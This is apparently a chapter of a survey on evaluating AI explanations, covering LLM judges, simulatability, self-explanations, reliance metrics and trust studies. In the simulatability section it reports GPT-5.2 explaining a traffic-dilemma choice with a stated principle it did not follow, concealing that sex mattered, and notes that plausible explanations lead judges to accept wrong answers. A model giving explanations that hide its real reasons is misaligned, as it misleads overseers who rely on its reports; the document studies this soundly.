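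*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto et al., 2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. Both groups gave higher ratings to longer explanations (correlations of 0.51 for the models and 0.46 for the people) and to text that was harder to read. The people gave their highest ratings to explanations from a generator that had no information about what the user had watched or how the recommender worked, so it made up the user's tastes. Both groups gave their lowest ratings to one-sentence explanations based on the path the recommender had actually followed through its data. These were also the shortest explanations, so length may account for much of the result, but their faithfulness to the recommender clearly didn't make up for their shortness.

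An explanation can also change a judge's verdict on the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge whether answers to questions about images were correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone and 29.7% of the same answers with a plain explanation attached. They also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so the explanations mostly made them more lenient and did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations, but text that gave no specific support for the answer did not. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more likely to accept wrong answers.

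*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, and found that the ratings changed when people also saw a model's argument for or against the answer. A rater who has just read an explanation is therefore not an independent standard for judging it.

A judge's verdict on an explanation depends heavily on the question asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of why a request had been denied under fixed rules, where a program can work out the true reasons. In one case, a family was refused public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. The explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason is true, but a family that acted on it alone would be refused again.

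Three language models judged 2,800 such explanations and rated the stated reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness in 84–89% of cases. Many of these ratings were deserved, but the judges barely distinguished explanations that named a real reason from those that didn't. Given one of each, they would have rated the one that named a real reason higher only 54–56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

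The equivalent figure for GPT-6 Luna was 97% when the question was whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. This question has a definite answer that depends on the rules, so a judge can't answer it well just by finding the explanation reasonable. It still requires a capable judge, since Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67%. Arunkumar V could tell the two judges apart only because the right answers were already known.

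## Simulatability

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. Unlike fidelity, it depends on the reader. A surrogate with a thousand rules might match a loan model's outputs perfectly and still leave a loan officer unable to predict its decisions.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Simulatability has also been used to describe models themselves. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. Short decision trees meet this definition and large neural networks don't, but size matters more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a very deep tree or a linear model with a great many features may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

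A year later, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tasks for measuring simulatability in experiments. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe them as follows:

- In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input.

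For a loan model, a forward question is whether it will approve a particular applicant. A counterfactual question is whether it would still refuse a rejected applicant if they earned $10,000 more. An auditor who wants to know whether the decision would change with the applicant's race is asking a counterfactual question.

### Isolating the explanation's contribution

Like a fidelity figure, accuracy at predicting a model means little without a baseline. Experimenters therefore need to measure

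simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain in accuracy from an explanation by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 points, so the normalized gain is 27%.

An explanation can improve a reader's predictions just by giving away the model's output. Someone who reads "refused because of high debts" can predict the refusal without learning anything about the model. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it is very common. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

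Hase and Bansal used four controls to rule out leakage and other shortcuts. They tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. They compared each person's predictions with that person's earlier ones, made after seeing the same examples without explanations. They chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so people couldn't succeed by giving the right answer themselves. And they required a prediction for every input, so that a method gained nothing from explanations that covered only a few easy cases.

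### Five methods tested on students

With these controls, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the output, the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the output, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the composite method combines these three with LIME.

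The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The first two columns and the last two split the same data in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
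| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on the income data and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even for those two methods the evidence is weak, because about one in 20 comparisons would reach significance by chance if no method helped. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

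One failure shows that an explanation can identify a word sufficient for a verdict without helping people predict the verdict when that word is removed. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's only rule was the presence of "bittersweet". People then had to predict the model's verdict after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The verdict became negative, which only 7 of 13 responses predicted.

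People also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A researcher who collected only these ratings would therefore have learned little about whether the explanations helped people predict the model's outputs.

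### Transparent models and large errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In most of the experiments, some participants had a model that used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one that used eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so the groups differed mainly in how the experimenters presented the model.

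The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. As expected, people who saw these weights predicted its outputs best. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's point that a model can be fully visible yet too big to simulate.

The experimenters then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because of the extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result with prices scaled down to typical US levels. On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple visible model no more closely than the complex hidden one, although they would have done better by following either.

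In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer did harm. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, which had no such step. But when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, those who saw the weights corrected the price about as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment.

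A pilot study suggests another possible cause. People who had learned the two-feature model's weights gave estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had apparently started to price apartments as the model did, which would make them less likely to find its mistakes strange.

The participants were laypeople using one simple kind of model, and each experiment included only one or two badly mispriced apartments. Still, the result separates predicting an output from recognizing that it is wrong, two skills that papers often treat as one. Both require knowing the model, but recognizing an error also requires knowing something about apartments and thinking about it at the time.

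### Formats people prefer and formats that help

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) directly tested whether people could find errors. They had GPT-5 solve 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems and write up each solution in six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the write-ups and asked 50 participants to find the faulty step, if there was one.

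| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

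The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. Plain reasoning was the best and also produced the fewest false alarms. Participants most often chose the series of subproblems as the easiest format for locating errors. They located most errors with it but also raised the most false alarms.

The mismatch is smaller than it first appears, because 26% and 22% of 50 people are 13 and 11 people, and plain reasoning also received the highest average ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. The false-alarm rates are uncertain too. The percentages suggest groups of about 25, so 7.7% and 20.8% would be two and five false alarms. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few people. Choosing a format by preference alone would have meant choosing one with which people failed to locate about four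 errors in ten.

### Language models that explain themselves

An explanation in plain words often implies a general rule, which makes it suitable for counterfactual simulation. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) found that these expectations are often wrong. For example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

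Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. A person, or in some tests GPT-4, then judged which of those questions the explanation implied an answer to. From these they calculated two scores:

- Precision is the share of the questions for which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the questions, so it is higher when the explanation applies to a wider variety of them.

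If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84% and GPT-3.5's about 77%, while guessing would give about 50%.

The measure responds to bad explanations. When the experimenters made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But people's plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

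Precision has no baseline, so it doesn't show how well people would have predicted the model without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) included a baseline. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a gain that Hong and Roth call modest and that is small enough to be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, so the explanations clearly made people feel that they understood the model, but there is little evidence that they understood it better.

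Mayne and colleagues report larger gains when language models make the predictions. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked five other models to predict the 18 models' answers for similar patients in the same dataset. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11–37%. In roughly 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

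Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information about the particular model by replacing them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But 88–95% of the gain remained with the replacement explanations, so most of the benefit must have come from what capable models in general would write about the case.

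### Language models as simulators

Language models are cheaper than human participants, but their scores may not match people's. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the predictions of two language-model judges by about 30 and 15 points, compared with 2 for people. On yes-or-no questions, a judge and a person made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

A language model can also predict another model without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of the outputs when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%,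 it had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved the predictions little. For a classifier of medical biographies, one explanation method linked dentists to "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. The average score was 71.2% with either method.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops a simulator from predicting the classifier's output just by solving the task itself, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates a new shortcut. They wrote a dummy explanation that revealed only which class each label stood for, and it beat every real method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

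### Predicting a feature from its label

Fuzzing is simulation applied to a single feature, since the rater predicts from a label whether the feature is active on the marked words. In a finer-grained version, a language model predicts how active the feature (or a single neuron) will be on each word of a new text. The score is often the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Suppose a feature labeled "words about cooking" has activity 0, 8, 6, 0 and 9 on the words of "The chef sliced the onions". If the language model predicts 0, 10, 10, 0 and 10, the correlation is 0.97.

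The score of 0.97 shows that the label describes when the feature is active in the sampled texts, but the test can easily miss rare uses. If the feature also responded to instructions for making poison, and these appeared in one text out of 10,000, a test on a few hundred texts would probably include none of them and the score would stay at 0.97. The score also doesn't measure what the feature does to the model's output. Heap and colleagues found that labels can score well on fuzzing even when the network has random weights.

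*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelled features help anyone predict the model's behaviour. The researchers first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original exchange and estimated whether a proposed edit of this kind would change the behaviour.

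Neither labelled sparse-autoencoder features nor two other tools that describe a model's internal activity in words improved these estimates. The tools usually picked up the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that such tools have helped in studies where experimenters had trained an unusual behaviour into the model, so the result may not apply to every kind of fault.

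### Predictable bad models

A model can be highly simulatable at any level of trustworthiness. One that refuses every loan is perfectly simulatable. So is one that refuses everyone of a particular race, once an explanation has revealed the rule, and that explanation could greatly improve people's predictions of the model. Chen and colleagues found a mild case of this. Models were less accurate at choosing the reply people preferred than at answering yes-or-no questions (66.7% against 75.9%), but their explanations were more precise when choosing replies (89.0% against 79.8%).

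Average accuracy can also be high when predictions fail in the cases that matter most. If an officer correctly predicts 98% of a loan model's decisions, the remaining 2% could include the decisions on every applicant from a small minority whom the model treats differently. Mayne and colleagues describe a similar failure in GPT-5.2. In an imagined traffic dilemma, the model let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to let the car continue again, and would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

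Predicting failures is a much better test. Suppose a loan model makes 40 wrong decisions in 1,000. An officer who assumes the model is always right will judge 96% of its decisions correctly and catch none of the errors. A second officer reads the explanations and flags 50 decisions as probably wrong, of which 32 are. This officer judges 97.4% of the decisions correctly, which is hardly better, but catches 80% of the errors. Among the decisions the second officer accepts, the error rate is 0.8% instead of 4%.

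Such a result would be strong evidence that the officer can use the model safely, provided that the officer made the predictions before learning the outcomes and did clearly worse without the explanations. The comparison without explanations is needed because some failures are obvious from the application alone. The result would be evidence about the officer and the model together, not the model alone. Lipton makes the related point that trust depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how many. If people know where it fails, they can handle those cases themselves.

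Explanations don't reliably provide this knowledge. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict the answers or failures of a model that answers questions about images. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model's weights to find apartments it would misprice. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it would price a small apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Their participants had the same weights but mostly missed the problem, perhaps because they were pricing apartments rather than looking for faults.

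## Task accuracy and appropriate reliance

A loan officer who can predict a model's mistakes will make better decisions only if they act on those predictions. Many experimenters therefore measure how often people decide correctly with a model's advice. Other papers report how often the model itself is correct. Both figures are called accuracy, but people's accuracy also depends on which advice they follow.

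### The model's own accuracy

Papers that propose an interpretable model often report that it is as accurate as an uninterpretable one. Suppose a short decision tree and a neural network each classify 90% of past loan applicants correctly. A bank that chooses the tree gives up no accuracy. But if the bank is trusting the model to be correct, this result shows only that the two models are equally trustworthy. Any advantage of the tree must come from what people do after reading it, which its accuracy doesn't measure.

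Accuracy is direct evidence that a model will be correct on cases like those in the test, since a worse model would score lower. It is poor evidence for most other contracts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained on several kinds of input, such as photographs and text, often relies on whichever is easier to learn, and that its accuracy doesn't show which one it used.

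A model trusted to be correct can fail in use even if it was accurate in testing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that learned that a history of asthma reduces the risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual account is that hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care, so fewer of them died. The test patients had received the same care, so the rule would have made the model more accurate on the test. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw the model's explanation, which revealed a problem that its accuracy could not.

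### A hundred decisions

People's accuracy with a model's advice is closer to what matters in practice, but it can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right in 80 cases. Without explanations, they follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rises from 68% to 76% because they follow more of the advice overall, even though they follow twice as much of the wrong advice as before.

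| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |

A paper could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 76% even if over-reliance doubled, from 8 cases to 16, and people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In this example, people would have done better by following the model every time, which would have given 80 correct decisions.

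Now suppose the model is right in only 50 cases and people keep the same habits. Without explanations they make 35 + 30 = 65 correct decisions, and with explanations 45 + 10 = 55. The same explanations now do harm. In general, if the model is right in a share a of cases and people follow a share r of right advice and w of wrong advice, then

share of correct decisions = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Here the explanations raise r by 0.2 and w by 0.4, so accuracy changes by 0.2a − 0.4(1 − a), or 0.6a − 0.4. Accuracy improves only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time. An experimenter who tests only an accurate model will conclude that the explanations help.

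Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

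Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the barest version to 66.9% with the fullest. People followed more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%). By the formula above, the gain of 5.1 points would shrink to 0.6 if the model were right only half the time and people still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates. Explanations alone also significantly increased how often people followed right advice, with no sign that people became better at rejecting wrong advice. In every version, people were less accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time.

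The participants received a fixed fee, so wrong decisions did not reduce their pay. People with money at stake might have read the explanations more critically.

### First decisions, advice and final decisions

The follow rates in this example don't show what people would have decided without the advice. Someone who follows wrong advice may have abandoned a right answer, or may have already made the same mistake as the model. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases by having people decide once before they see the advice and again afterward. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

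In the 100-case example, suppose that people's first decisions are right 60% of the time, whether or not the model's advice is right, and that people never change an answer the model agrees with. We can then calculate the number of cases of each kind from the follow rates.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Excluded | 48 | 48 |
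| Right | Right | Wrong | Excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Excluded | 8 | 8 |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four combinations in which the first decision matches the advice. If the person then keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the model or on themselves, and if they abandon it, they are relying on neither. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four remaining outcomes. The common measures of reliance are:

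- Agreement is the share of all final decisions that match the advice.
- Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer.
- Over-reliance, in the broad sense, is the share of wrong advice that people follow.
- Under-reliance, in the broad sense, is the share of right advice that people reject.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switches.
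- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person doesn't switch.

In the example, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 64% | 88% |
| Switching | 18% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | 25% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 33% |

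Without explanations, over-reliance is 40%, but all eight errors were mistakes people had already made on their own, and the model never led anyone to abandon a right answer. With explanations, it led people to abandon eight right answers.

Papers also calculate "over-reliance" in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of such measures, defines it as the number of right answers abandoned for wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements. With explanations, this rate is 8/44, or 18%. Measured instead as the share of wrong advice followed, it is 80%, and as the share of right first answers abandoned for wrong advice, it is 67%. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so an over-reliance rate means little unless the paper states the denominator.

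Measures of agreement and switching don't account for whether the advice is right, so they can't show whether reliance is appropriate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time and people who agree with it two thirds of the time. These people could be right in every case, if they reject only wrong advice, or in a third of cases, if they reject only right advice.

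### Reading the two relative measures together

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are informative only together, because someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and someone who always ignores it scores 100% on the second. A person who can't tell good advice from bad will switch to the model's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their two scores will add up to about 100%. Only a higher total shows that they can tell the difference. In the example, the total falls from 125% to 108% when people see explanations.

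Schemmer and colleagues used both measures in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. A classifier gave advice, and about half the participants also saw the words that LIME rated most influential. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
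| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People rejected 71.9% of wrong advice, which the paper takes to mean that they could often recognize it. But they also rejected 70.4% of right advice, so they seem to have kept their own answers about seven times in ten whether the advice was right or wrong. The share of wrong advice they rejected (71.9%) and the share of right advice they accepted (29.6%) add up to 101.5%, almost exactly the 100% we would expect from people who couldn't tell the difference.

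With highlighted words, the total is 108.3%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the model more, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. If people's willingness to follow advice had risen equally for right and wrong advice, relative self-reliance would have fallen by about 9 points. It fell by 2.4, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a 9-point fall. The questionnaires showed no effect of the highlights on trust.

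Asking for a first decision may also change people's behaviour because, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up. For experiments with no first decision, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes comparing people who see the advice with a separate group who don't. If 50% of those who don't see the advice disagree with the model about a case, but only 30% of those who see it do, the estimated acceptance rate is 20/50, or 40%. This method avoids the commitment problem but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

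### When following every time is sensible

Low relative self-reliance isn't always a mistake. In the 100-case example, people and the model initially disagree in 44 cases, and the model is right in 32 of them. Someone who knows only the two answers should therefore side with the model every time. Their relative self-reliance would be zero, but they would make 80 correct decisions, more than people in either condition.

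To do better, they need information about the individual case that helps them find the 12 disagreements in which they are right. An explanation could supply some of it. With perfect judgement they would make 92 correct decisions, missing only the eight cases in which both they and the model are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes judging people against a similar benchmark, the accuracy they could reach by optimally combining their own prediction with the model's. A team may fall short of this benchmark because people use the advice badly. But if the benchmark is no higher than the model's own accuracy, using the advice better won't make the team more accurate than the model alone.

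Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for a team to beat the model alone. Let IA be the number of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice, and CA the number with a wrong first decision and right advice. If people keep every answer the model agrees with, the team wins when

relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA.

People working with the model are more accurate than the model alone only if they correct more of its errors than they reject correct recommendations. Without explanations, they correct 12 errors and reject 24 correct recommendations. With explanations, they correct 4 and reject 8, so they are less accurate than the model in both cases. A more accurate model makes fewer errors for people to correct, so the condition is harder to meet.

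### What studies of reliance have found

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI system. The results may therefore not apply to a radiologist or a loan officer, who would know more about the task and have more to lose.

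Their summary of interventions lists no effect on appropriate reliance for example-based explanations, which show similar known cases, or for feature-based ones, such as highlighted words. It lists a positive effect for some other approaches, including ones that make people think harder before they accept advice.

The finding of no effect is based on only three studies of example-based explanations and two of feature-based ones. The two feature-based studies don't include the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, although it is among the 22 studies and found that highlighted words increased relative AI reliance.

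A finding of "no effect" can also result from two effects that cancel out. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw examples accepted more good advice than people who saw feature-based explanations (higher relative AI reliance), but resisted less bad advice than people who saw no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). Whether showing examples helps depends on how often the model is wrong.

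### Beating the better of the two

A stricter test is whether people with a model do better than both the people alone and the model alone, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance. To pass, people have to know something about when to follow the model. Following it every time would only match its accuracy, and following it at random would, on average, give an accuracy between their own and the model's.

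Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies in which explanations had helped teams, and found that in none of them did the team do better than the model alone. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model's help reduced people's average error from $331,000 to $232,000, but the model's own average error was $200,000. When a model is this much better than people, anything that makes them follow it more will tend to improve their results, whether or not it informs them.

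Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the model's accuracy to people's. Their participants judged beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and, on the reviews, a larger one for exceeding 90% accuracy. Blindly following the model would not earn them the larger bonus, because it was right only 84% of the time.

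On all three tasks, people with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the model's verdict and confidence and 88% for those who also saw an explanation of the verdict. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the verdict and confidence. The margin of error for the beer reviews was about 1.5 points, so any benefit from explanations there would be small.

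Explanations of the model's answer tended to improve decisions when the model was right. When the model was wrong, explanations made decisions worse on the beer reviews and logic questions, but improved them by about 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot the model's mistakes about books without help. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they may have become warier of the model over time.

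This comparison is demanding because the confidence figure already helps people decide when to follow the model. An explanation could still help where no reliable confidence figure exists. Where one does, a paper that compares its explanations only with a bare verdict may credit them with a benefit that a single number would provide.

### Meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

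The results varied widely, and the strongest predictor was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
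| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the earlier point that recognizing an overpriced apartment requires knowing something about apartments. But researchers did not assign expertise at random, and the tasks differ in other ways, so expertise may not be the cause.

The finding about explanations has a similar weakness, because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. However, Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that also found that AI advice improved performance and that explanations did not improve it further.

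Most of those experiments predate modern language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and saw much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the small share of results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

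This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, and it doesn't show that explanations helped people recognize errors. In the 100-case example, people are right 60% of the time alone, 68% with advice, and 76% with advice and explanations. The explanations increase the gain over people alone, but they also make people worse at recognizing wrong advice.

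### Advice without a single right answer

All these measures require the experimenter to know whether each piece of advice is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security vulnerability. The programmer may have followed right advice if the contract is that the program will run, but the same decision is over-reliance if the contract is that it will be secure. An experimenter who checked only whether the program ran would count the decision as a success.

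## Trust reported in questionnaires

In trust questionnaires, researchers only ask people how they feel about a model, so they don't need to know which advice was right, as they would to measure appropriate reliance. They usually show an explanation to some participants and not to others, ask everyone to rate their trust on a scale, and count the explanation as a success if the average is higher among those who saw it.

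Some researchers have the same people give ratings before and after they see an explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study of this kind with 213 participants, whose total trust scores rose with every explanation format. The researchers concluded that people trust systems more when the systems provide explanations. But the questionnaire also asked about people's general propensity to trust, and those scores rose too. An explanation of one system shouldn't change a general disposition much, so part of the increase may reflect a more favourable mood or the effect of answering the same questions twice.

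### Perceived and demonstrated trust

One objection to trust ratings is that researchers seldom know whether the model deserves trust. Miller raises another, that ratings measure only perceived trust, the trust people report. People demonstrate trust when they rely on a model even though they could lose something by doing so.

Miller describes an experiment that addresses both objections. Participants become familiar with two systems, one of which the researchers know to be better, and see explanations of both. They then choose which system will do each new task, without seeing either system's answer. If the explanations help people tell the systems apart, participants should choose the better one more often than people who saw no explanations. Participants earn a bonus for good results, so they have something to lose. Miller would still collect trust ratings, because a method that makes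 people rely on a system they say they distrust would also be undesirable.

### The average effect on trust

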